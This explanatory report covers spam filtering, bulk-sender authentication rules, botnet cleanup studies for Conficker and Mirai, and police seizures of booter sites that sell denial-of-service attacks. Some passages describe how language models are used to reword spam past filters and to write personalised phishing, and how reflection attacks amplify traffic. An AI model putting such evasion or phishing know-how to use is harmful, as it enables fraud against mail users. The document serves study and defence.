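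Large providers now filter mail with neural networks, which take account of word order and context. These filters combine the text with the sender's history, authentication results, links, attachments and users' reports, so an innocent word or two makes little difference.

### What filtering costs the spammer

If better filters cut the share of spam delivered from 1% to 0.1%, a spammer has to send ten times as many messages to make the same sales. At the botnet price of about $80 per million messages, the cost of each delivered message rises from 0.8 cents to 8 cents. With the $49 margin from the Storm example, a spammer who hires a botnet then needs about one in 610 recipients to buy something to break even, up from about one in 6,100.

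If a filter blocks 90% of spam, a spammer who owns a botnet may respond by sending more. Doubling the volume gives mail servers twice as much spam to process, but recipients still see 80% less than they would without the filter. The spammer would have to send ten times as much to reach as many inboxes as before, which is hard because a botnet has limited capacity and a larger campaign gives filters more examples to learn from.

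### How much spam filters stop

The security publication Virus Bulletin tests spam filters every quarter. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports the results of the May 2026 test, which sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through ten full security products and one free, open-source filter. Nine of the ten full products caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam without blocking any legitimate messages. The table shows the best and worst of those nine and the two products that did less well.

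| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.99% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 93.0% | 94.1% | 2 |
| Rspamd (open source) | 68.0% | 54.8% | 39 |

In the FTC's 2005 test, two free mail services had blocked 86% and 95% of spam, so filters seem to have improved greatly, although the two tests used different mail.

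The published results probably make the industry look better than it is, since half of the products in the programme were tested privately. Most of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, a network of bait addresses, which attracts mass mailings more than messages written for one person. A product that blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages could still have a true error rate of up to about one in 400. Results can also change quickly. Coro Email Security caught 92.8% of the spam in Virus Bulletin's March test and 99.9% in May.

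Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At those rates, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day would still have reached inboxes. The true number could be higher, because Google can count only the missed messages that it or its users later recognise.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

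A business can't choose its customers' mail providers, so it has to meet those providers' conditions. Gmail and Yahoo have so many users that few businesses can do without access to them. The two companies could therefore impose sender authentication on firms in every country, which no national anti-spam law had done.

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google defines these as senders of close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. It counts all mail from the same primary domain together, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing its mail among subdomains.

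Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. MediaPost's *Gmail Draws The Line, Adds Tough Anti-Spam Rules* explains that they must also let people unsubscribe with one click and process the request within two days. EmailCloud's *2024* adds that they must keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3%. Google at first returned temporary errors to senders who broke the rules, to give them time to comply. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that the company stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

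Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's findings that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of the year.

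These figures measure authentication, and much of the change probably came from legitimate companies correcting their settings. The reduction equals about 724 million messages a day, which would be only about 5% of the unwanted mail Gmail was already blocking, even if all of them had been spam. The more lasting benefit is that criminals find it harder to use a well-known company's exact domain name, and filters can treat unauthenticated bulk mail with more suspicion.

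### Spam levels in 2025 and 2026

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing reports*. The share rose again late in the year, reaching 52.87% in November. Kaspersky's figure for 2017 was 56% (Bisson, 2018). There were 1.27 spam messages for each legitimate one in 2017 and 0.82 in 2025, a fall of about 36%. Spam's share is still not far below the "over half" that the US Congress estimated in 2003, even though filters now keep most spam out of inboxes.

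Other companies report different levels because they see different mail. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) found that a third of 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 were spam or malicious. Kaspersky traced 32.5% of spam in 2025 to Russia and 10.6% to the United States. In Virus Bulletin's September 2026 test, Răileanu and Luca traced 3.4% to Russia and 67.5% to the United States.

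Spam at the Russian provider Mail fell by a third in the third quarter of 2026, while total mail rose by 12% (CNews, *Аналитика «Почты Mail» за III квартал 2026 г*, 2026). But a lower count doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Yandex, another large Russian provider, found that spammers were replacing mass mailings with small, targeted ones in the first half of 2026 (CNews, *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок*, 2026).

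### Hijacked accounts and trusted services

Filters rely heavily on a sender's reputation, so criminals try to use someone else's. A thousand newly created Google accounts cost about $170 on the black market, according to Google's *New research* (2015). To match the botnet price of $80 per million messages, a spammer had to send about 2,100 messages from each 17-cent account before Google closed it. Spammers might still prefer these accounts, because mail from Google's servers was more likely to arrive.

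A hijacked account is even more valuable because it has a history of normal correspondence. One phishing message in the May 2026 test apparently came from a real company's Microsoft 365 account. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated it as unlikely to be spam. The dangerous link was inside an attached document, where a filter that reads only the message would miss it. Barracuda reports that 34% of companies have at least one account takeover every month. Phishers' choice of targets also suggests strong demand for accounts. *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), from the anti-phishing industry association APWG, found that 29.1% of phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026 targeted logins for webmail and online business software, up from 20% in the first.

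Criminals can also get a reputable service to send the message for them. Kaspersky describes scammers who put their text into Google Forms or OpenAI invitations, so that the victim receives a genuine automatic notification containing a fraudulent link. Răileanu and Luca found a similar message sent through Jira, a widely used system for tracking work requests. A mail provider can't block these services without also blocking notifications that people need.

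Some phishers authenticate their own domains. In the September test, Răileanu and Luca describe a fake payment reminder that was sent through Amazon's bulk-mail service and carried a valid signature from its sender's domain. The link led to a page that checked the visitor's browser before redirecting it, which made the fraud hard for automatic scanners to detect. Nine of the ten full products still performed well enough overall to be certified.

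Other attacks give a filter little to inspect. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational, meaning they asked for a reply or a routine business action and often had no link or attachment. QR codes hide a link in an image and move the victim to a phone, which may be outside the company's protection. Microsoft reports that phishing with QR codes more than doubled between January and March 2026, while the total number of phishing emails it detected fell from 2.9 billion to 2.6 billion a month.

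Criminals also move to other channels. Kaspersky found Google Calendar invitations that asked recipients to continue the conversation on WhatsApp, where mail filters can't check the messages. *ALHD* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written Arabic, cites APWG figures showing a 22% rise in phishing by text message in the third quarter of 2024. This doesn't prove that better email filters caused the move, since legitimate businesses and their customers were also using messaging apps more.

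### Spam written by language models

The best estimate of how much spam AI writes comes from Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The team ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. It measured false alarms by running the detectors on emails from before the launch of ChatGPT, which almost certainly contained no AI-written text. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that AI wrote more than 51% of the spam and about 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. These estimates are for April 2025, and the shares have probably risen since, because language models have become much more capable.

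KnowBe4, a company that sells training against phishing, gives a much higher figure, 82% of phishing emails. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, repeats it. Both figures could be right, because KnowBe4 counted phishing and the university team counted mostly ordinary spam, but the team's method is easier to check.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, and suggested this "likely" helps them pass filters. Attackers also seemed to be testing which wordings worked best. But the sample contained only messages that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show whether AI-written messages escape detection more often.

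Laboratory tests suggest that rewording spam with a language model can get it past filters, at least older ones. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had a language model reword spam that the open-source filter SpamAssassin had already caught. With the original technical headers in place, 9.4% of the reworded messages got through, compared with 73.7% when most of the headers were removed. Rewording can remove the words a Bayesian filter looks for, but it doesn't change where a message came from. The higher figure is based on only 137 messages, and the spam was almost 20 years old.

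*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) tested real mail services with 63 phishing messages written by GPT-4o. Teesside University reports that Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. These rates are below Google's 99.9%, but the test included no human-written messages, so it can't show whether the services would have blocked more of those. A few dozen test messages also lack the bulk-sending pattern that filters use to identify most spam.

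The Virus Bulletin results suggest that AI-written mass mailings rarely get past filters. If half of the spam in the May 2026 test was AI-written, a filter that caught 99.9% of all the spam missed at most 0.2% of the AI-written half. Nobody measured the actual share, but these filters could be failing badly against AI-written spam only if such spam were very rare. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, also saw little cause for concern as long as AI-written spam remained text-based.

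The greater danger is that AI makes personalised messages cheap to produce. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which a program searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a tailored email. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing. Generic messages did equally well whether a person or a language model had written them, so the increase came from the personal details rather than better prose. In the profit formula, tripling the response rate offsets a two-thirds cut in the share of messages delivered. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

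Defenders can also use language models. In that second study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and raised no false alarms. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that language models were good at recognising phishing but had trouble separating spam from wanted mail. That distinction is partly subjective, since an advertisement can be spam to one person and welcome to another who signed up for it.

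### Lost mail, small senders and large providers

A filter that wrongly blocks a job offer or a hospital appointment can do more harm than one that lets an advertisement through. Virus Bulletin therefore deducts five points from a filter's score for each percentage point of legitimate mail it blocks. Someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose one every 20 days at an error rate of 0.1%, and more than one a day at the 3.3% rate of the open-source filter Rspamd. Filters are more likely to block newsletters, which resemble spam. Zoho Mail blocked none of the ordinary legitimate messages but 2 of the 53 newsletters.

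The 2024 rules added work for legitimate senders, although those who sent little mail had few changes to make. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders didn't know about the new requirements. Some small organisations, such as a charity that sends one large appeal, may also have to follow the bulk rules permanently. According to OneSignal, which sends messages for businesses, a domain keeps its bulk-sender status even if its daily volume later falls.

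Filtering also favours large mail providers. They can recognise a campaign sooner because they see it arrive in millions of mailboxes and receive far more user reports. An organisation that runs its own mail server with a free filter may get much weaker protection, as Rspamd's 68% suggests, and so has a good reason to move its mail to a large company. Each move gives the large providers more data and more power over senders. Google and Yahoo used that power to spread authentication faster than legislation had, but they also set the thresholds and penalties themselves, and a sender they reject cannot reach those users by email.

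## Cleaning infected machines: Conficker and Mirai

A takedown cuts off a botnet's operator but leaves the malware on the infected machines, so an operator who regains a single domain name may recover thousands of them. The weakness that let the malware in usually remains too, and other criminals can exploit it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that in late 2014 about 15% of the 1.9 million internet addresses with GameoverZeus, then an active threat, also showed signs of Conficker, a worm its operators had abandoned years earlier. Changing and shared addresses inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%, even though each infection affected only a small percentage of broadband customers.

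### Who can clean a machine

| Who | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Remove the malware, change the password or unplug the device | Seldom knows about the infection |
| Internet provider | Match an address to a customer, then notify or disconnect them | Bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others |
| Software maker | Send out updates and removal tools automatically | Malware can switch off updates |
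| Device maker | Correct the device's built-in software | Earns nothing from supporting a cheap product after the sale |
| Police with a court order | Send the malware a command that disables it | Alters private property, and may leave the original weakness in place |

Police used the last method against the loader Emotet. Botnet operators may resist. The U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes hackers who tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports a short burst of new break-ins in December 2023, when the FBI was taking down another botnet that hackers in China used.

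### Blocking Conficker's domain names in advance

In October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows that let attackers run programs on other people's computers. Conficker began to exploit the flaw a month later. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Conficker also turned off Windows updates, so Microsoft could not easily repair infected machines.

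Like Srizbi, Conficker calculated new domain names for infected machines to try, 250 a day for each of its two early versions. The security firm Support Intelligence began buying all 500 names each day with its own money, as FireEye had briefly done against Srizbi. In February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, several registries and some researchers formed what became the Conficker Working Group, and the registries agreed to block the names themselves (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*).

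Conficker's authors responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 top-level domains, starting on 1 April. Even at $6 each, buying those names would have cost $300,000 a day. The group had less than three weeks to contact registries around the world, and some registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello, who worked on security at ICANN, concluded that blocking domain names this way does not scale.

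The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. Nearly all thought they had kept the botnet from its author, and the group considered its biggest failure to be not cleaning the infected machines. They were assessing their own work, but later events largely support them. Still, the author updated nearly a million machines to the new version, helped by two mistakes in the blocking. The new version could also pass updates directly from one machine to another, which blocking domain names cannot prevent. In April 2009 these machines received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100.

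### Six years of cleanup in 62 countries

The working group directed many of the blocked domain names to servers that logged every infected machine trying to connect. Asghari and colleagues used these logs, from February 2009 to September 2014, to compare cleanup in 62 countries. Conficker suits this comparison because its operators had abandoned it, so the later decline in infections mostly reflects what owners, providers and software makers did.

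The team counted addresses by the hour, since a German customer's address typically changed every day and a weekly count would have included the same machine several times. It then divided the count by the number of broadband subscribers. After the peak, infections in each country fell by a fairly constant percentage:

infections = peak × e^(−γ × weeks since the peak)

The median γ was 0.009 per week, which means that infections fell by 37% a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)) and halved in about a year and a half. The annual fall ranged from 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

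Several countries, including Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea, ran national anti-botnet programmes. These typically collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers and gave customers free removal tools or telephone support. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries (p = 0.54).

With so few programmes, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Conficker may also be a poor test case, because providers had little reason to contact customers about a botnet that no longer did anything. Staff at the German programme said much of the country's response came before the programme opened in 2010. In the Netherlands, consumer providers' share of infections fell from 72% to 37% between 2010 and 2013, so their networks were cleaned up much faster than those of Dutch businesses and institutions. Other countries with programmes showed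 no comparable shift.

Background conditions were more clearly connected to how far Conficker spread. The team divided each country's peak by the share of people using vulnerable versions of Windows. Software piracy and a general index of digital development together accounted for 78% of the remaining variation between countries. Countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those of countries with low piracy and similar development. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommended sending security updates to everyone, including users of pirated software.

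The only background factor the team compared with the speed of cleanup was the replacement of old Windows versions, which could shrink the botnet as people bought new computers. The link was weak. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than those versions did, so people with infected machines seem to have kept them longer than average.

Finland's experience provides some evidence that sustained cleanup efforts work. It has had a system for notifying customers of infections since 2005, and its infection rates have been consistently low. But Finland is also wealthy and technically developed, which was associated with low infection rates in other countries.

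### How Mirai spreads through factory passwords

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infects internet-connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and home routers. An infected device contacts random internet addresses to find other devices that accept remote logins, then tries a short list of factory-set user names and passwords. If a login succeeds, the new device downloads Mirai and starts searching too. After the release of Mirai's source code, other criminals added more ways to infect devices.

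Mirai usually runs only in a device's memory, so switching the device off removes it, but the factory password still works when the device comes back on. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), researchers infected seven devices with Mirai and restarted them. All seven came back clean, but six caught Mirai again, in less than an hour on average and in under two minutes for the router. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password. Manufacturers could add that protection without the owner having to do anything.

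### Email notices compared with isolation

More than 87% of the IP addresses with Mirai infections belonged to consumer broadband providers, which know who their customers are. To test how well a provider can clean up infections, Çetin and colleagues ran a randomised trial from November 2017 to April 2018 at a European provider with several million customers.

The provider isolated 40 customers with infected devices. They could reach only 41 approved websites, such as banks and webmail, and any other page they tried to open was replaced by a warning and a list of steps to take. They could restore their connection by filling in a form about what they had done, though the provider withdrew this option from customers with repeated infections. Another 40 customers received the same advice by email, and a control group of 43 received no warning for two weeks. A separate group of 97 customers had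 been isolated before the trial and received an older version of the warning.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Isolation | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Isolation before the trial, older warning | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean only if none of their three data sources showed the infection again in the following three weeks. By that measure, email made no detectable difference. Isolation reduced the share of customers still infected by 18 points, from 26% to 8%. The groups were small, so the true reduction could be between about 3 and 33 points.

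The 74% in the control group is surprisingly high. Restarts probably explain part of it, because people often switch off devices at home. On the same company's business network, where equipment tends to run all the time, only 58% of customers became clean without a notice.

Restarts cannot explain why the infections stayed away, because the laboratory devices quickly caught Mirai again. Over the next five months, only 5 of the 97 customers from before the trial reappeared in the data. Isolation may not explain this either, since most of the control group also remained clean for at least three weeks, although they received no warning. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

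### Why isolation worked and why it is rare

Customers were more likely to notice a warning if they were isolated than if they were emailed. In interviews, all 18 people from the trial's isolation group remembered reading the warning, compared with 6 of 16 from the email group. Some recipients had suspected that the message was a fraud. Customers could deal with the infection without understanding it. About a third of those isolated said they had run antivirus software on a computer, which doesn't clean an infected camera, but around 40% reported disconnecting a device, compared with only 7.5% of the email group. Isolation also stops an infected device from attacking anyone while its owner works out what to do.

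Isolation is expensive for the provider, though. In the trial, 21 of the 40 isolated customers contacted the help desk, and isolation cleaned up about seven more connections than doing nothing would have, so the provider had to assist about three customers for each extra cleanup. Across both isolation groups, 22 of 137 customers complained that they could not work, and six threatened to cancel. The provider pays for this, but the main beneficiaries are the targets of the botnet's attacks, who are mostly other companies' customers. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* also concludes that isolation "works but is costly".

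Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may need to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks. A duty on every provider would also make providers less afraid of losing customers to a more lenient competitor. Noroozian adds that many of the exploited devices are the providers' own routers. A provider that manages its routers remotely could fix them without involving the customer.

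### Device botnets in 2025 and 2026

Malware in recent device botnets is often much harder for an owner to remove. In BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of Android devices, some machines had the malware when they left the factory, some downloaded it when the buyer first switched them on, and others got it from unofficial app shops (CGU, 2025). Operators use such devices for denial-of-service attacks, or rent out their connections through residential proxy services, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home.

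The Kimwolf botnet infected millions of Android TV boxes by exploiting a flaw in these proxy services. Through one box, it could reach other devices on the same home network that were not directly exposed to the internet. After the security company Synthient published its research on Kimwolf in January 2026, dozens of proxy services fixed the flaw, which was far more practical than contacting millions of owners. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), the fixes helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators found far easier to manage.

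On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. Krebs on Security (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* reports that they had carried out over 300,000 attacks, some among the largest on record. In July the FBI seized hundreds of domain names belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that it accused of running Popa, a botnet of TV boxes.

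Google and several partners then dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that a manufacturer, Videostrong, built and ran it for profit. If an owner deleted the malware, the box reinstalled it at the next restart, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). Restarting a device removes Mirai but not this malware, so an owner's safest option is to unplug the box for good.

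Google expected the operation to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices. This forecast of lost access doesn't measure how much fraud or how many attacks the operation prevented. Google noted that Videostrong's criminal customers had other ways to distribute their software. Earlier in the year, Google had disabled much of IPIDEA, another proxy network, and iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reported that this removed millions of devices from criminals' reach. Other proxy services were still using Videostrong's boxes months later.

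### Laws against default passwords

Since January 2020, California has required each connected device to have a unique password or make the buyer choose one before first use. Britain banned shared default passwords in April 2024. Its law also covers importers and shops, and allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The main requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which include secure default settings, apply from December 2027.

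There appears to be no published estimate of how much either existing law has reduced infections. Any effect would be gradual because the rules apply to new products. If owners replaced 15% of their devices each year, 44% of the old ones would still be in use after five years. Mirai also spreads worldwide, so a camera in a country without such a law can attack a website in Britain. But a manufacturer that changes its design for California or Britain may well sell the same version everywhere.

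The recent growth of device botnets is poor evidence that these laws failed, because Kimwolf and XCPE did not depend on factory passwords. But it suggests that a password rule covers too little. A manufacturer that installs malware itself can comply and still sell infected boxes. Google has banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices, which could cost the company far more than a fine. But the BADBOX devices with factory-installed malware ran the open-source version of Android, which manufacturers can use without Google's certification.

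## Seizing websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

People without a botnet can buy denial-of-service attacks from booter websites. Since 2015, PayPal and police forces in many countries have tried to shrink this trade by closing accounts, seizing websites and warning customers.

### How a booter works

A customer opens an account, pays and enters the address to attack. The cheapest plans cost a few dollars. About $20 buys unlimited ten-minute attacks for a month, according to *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. These attacks can disconnect a home, a school or a poorly defended business, but rarely a major website. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt an exam.

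Booters mostly use reflection. The booter sends small requests to misconfigured servers and forges the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. If each reply is 50 times the size of the request, a booter that sends 30 megabits a second can hit the victim with 1.5 gigabits a second. Other attacks come directly from botnets.

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, bought attacks on their own test network from four booters. Ordinary plans cost $8 to $20 and delivered 1.4 gigabits a second on average. A $179 premium plan, advertised as at least 80 gigabits a second, peaked at about 20. The attacks that abused internet time servers used only 868 of the roughly nine million suitable ones. Repairing those servers would therefore achieve little, because booters could easily find others.

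Many small booters have no attack capacity of their own and automatically pass their orders to a larger booter. When researchers later logged such orders arriving at seized sites, ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the orders.

### Why researchers can measure the trade

Researchers count attacks by running decoy servers that appear to be misconfigured. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy records the victim's address but doesn't forward the attack. About three quarters of booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers. Researchers can check both sets of figures against databases leaked from several booters.

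*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared its decoy records with the leaked logs of Webstresser, a leading booter. The decoys recorded 97% of the attacks that used one of three common reflection methods, but only a third of all attacks in the logs. They also miss attacks sent directly from botnets, so if booters switch to botnets, the decoys will record a decline even if the number of attacks stays the same.

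### PayPal's account closures

In 2015, researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen booters to find the PayPal accounts that received the payments. PayPal then seized the accounts and their balances (NYU Center for Cybersecurity, *Following the Money Hobbled vDOS Attack-for-Hire Service*, 2017). Brand owners had used a similar tactic against spam shops.

The best evidence for the effect is the leaked records of vDOS, a large booter. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy found in *Booted* that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years from 915,000 attacks, or about 65 cents an attack. Its revenue peaked at more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by its last full month, according to a passage that PYMNTS quotes. Customers could still pay in Bitcoin, but only 11% of those who had used PayPal switched.

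vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators in September 2016. The halving of its revenue is also a single case without a comparison, and customers who left may have gone to other booters. *Stress Testing the Booters* tracked 23 booters and found that most had serious trouble taking PayPal payments. The sample left out any booter that never managed to use PayPal again, so it may understate the damage.

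### Five falls in attacks, 2016–2018

Collier and colleagues studied weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019 using interrupted time series analysis. They accounted for seasonal variation and a rising trend, looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, and matched these periods to known events.

| Event | Attacks compared with expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
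| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser seizure and arrests, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of Mirai's authors and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domain names, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

HackForums was the main place booters advertised, and its owner closed the section they used after a call from an FBI agent. The longest reduction in the table followed the closure, although booters later found customers through Discord and Telegram.

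The method makes it easy to find a plausible cause for any fall in attacks, since there was nearly always a recent arrest or court case. The usual significance tests also assume that researchers choose the dates in advance, so these results are less certain than their p-values suggest. Differences between countries provide some evidence that the interventions caused the falls. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but did not clearly change in Russia, where the operators' customers had less to fear from Western police. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

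### Police advertisements in Britain

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, with each country's attacks indexed to 100 in June 2016. Attacks rose in both countries during 2017, with a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, the American slope increased to 6.8 while the British slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on Britain stayed level until August, then rose again.

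The evidence for this campaign is stronger than most of the evidence in the table because it includes a comparison country. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just as the campaign began, but the associated fall in attacks on Britain lasted only three weeks. The Webstresser operation reduced attacks on the United States for four weeks and had no clear effect on Britain, so it should have narrowed the gap between the two countries. The comparison assumes that customers mostly attack people in their own country, which is plausible for gamers. However, this is only one campaign, and similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe later had mixed, short-term effects.

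### Two results for the December 2018 seizures

On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domain names and that three operators had been arrested. Collier and colleagues estimated that attacks were about a third below the expected level for ten weeks. Kopp and colleagues studied traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers and found no significant reduction in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. They did find much less traffic going to the misconfigured servers, including a 60% fall in traffic to time servers at one provider.

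Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 and 40 days after the seizures with the same number of days before, while Collier and colleagues compared attacks with the level expected from the earlier trend. Collier and colleagues estimated that attacks were already 40% below that level during the eight weeks that included the earlier days Kopp and colleagues used, and 32% below it after the seizures. Comparing the two periods directly would show no fall in either team's data. The seizures reduced attacks only if attacks would otherwise have returned to their old trend in December, which neither study can establish.

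The teams also counted different attacks. Collier and colleagues included small ones, and the decline they saw was mainly in attacks reflected off directory servers. Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received more than one gigabit a second from more than ten time servers. This filter excluded 78% of the possible victims in their data. The seizures could therefore have spared many home users without noticeably reducing the traffic that large networks carried.

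The fall in traffic to the misconfigured servers is harder to explain. Some of that traffic may have come from booters scanning for servers to use. The scanning would stop when a booter closed, but this wouldn't directly affect any victim. Kopp and colleagues concluded that the seizures left the servers available for others to exploit. One seized booter was attracting visitors at a new address within three days, and its old customers' passwords still worked.

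### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a much larger campaign. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. In May 2023 it seized 13 more from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. Both rounds of seizures were part of Operation PowerOFF, a continuing international campaign against booters. The researchers had helped police rank the targets, and they hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could count people who tried to visit.

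Booters could replace a seized domain name as easily as spam shops could. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, with a median delay of 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones. After the May seizures, the nine booters that had been seized twice took a median of one hour to get a working site up once they had registered a new name.

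But the returning booters' new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than their old ones. Customers had to find the new address and register again, and a major directory of booters had closed after the December seizures. Only a quarter of the IP addresses that tried to reach a seized site tried more than one of them, which suggests many customers didn't know where else to go.

Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20–40% after the December seizures. They used data from two networks of decoys (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from the security company Netscout, and the booters' own totals. The table converts the coefficients in their models, which allow for trend and season, into percentage changes, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. UDP is the internet protocol that makes reflection possible.

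| Source | December 2022 seizures | May 2023 seizures | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | −39% | +27% (n.s.) | −37% |
| AmpPot (UDP) | −43% | −33% (n.s.) | +24% (n.s.) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | −16% | +3% (n.s.) | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | −1% (n.s.) | +3% (n.s.) | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | 0% (n.s.) | −9% (n.s.) |

All four sources showed a significant fall after the December seizures. However, Hopscotch and Netscout recorded falls of about the same size a year earlier, when police had seized nothing. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures.

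The decoy data are too noisy to rule out a sizeable effect from the May seizures. For AmpPot, the margin of error runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. The booters' own totals vary less and suggest a change of at most about 9% in either direction.

The reduction after the December seizures lasted at most about six weeks. A 30% fall over six weeks prevents fewer attacks than booters normally carry out in two weeks. Police choose the Christmas holidays because young people have more time then for games and attacks, so even a short reduction can be worthwhile.

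The number of attacks recovered even though the seized booters did not regain their visitors. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures, and new small ones opened. Website visits are a poor measure of the number of attacks because the heaviest customers can order attacks through a program instead of the website. One customer's program kept sending orders to a seized site for months, probably on behalf of a smaller booter. The seizures may have driven away many casual customers who accounted for relatively few attacks.

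### Fake booters run by the police

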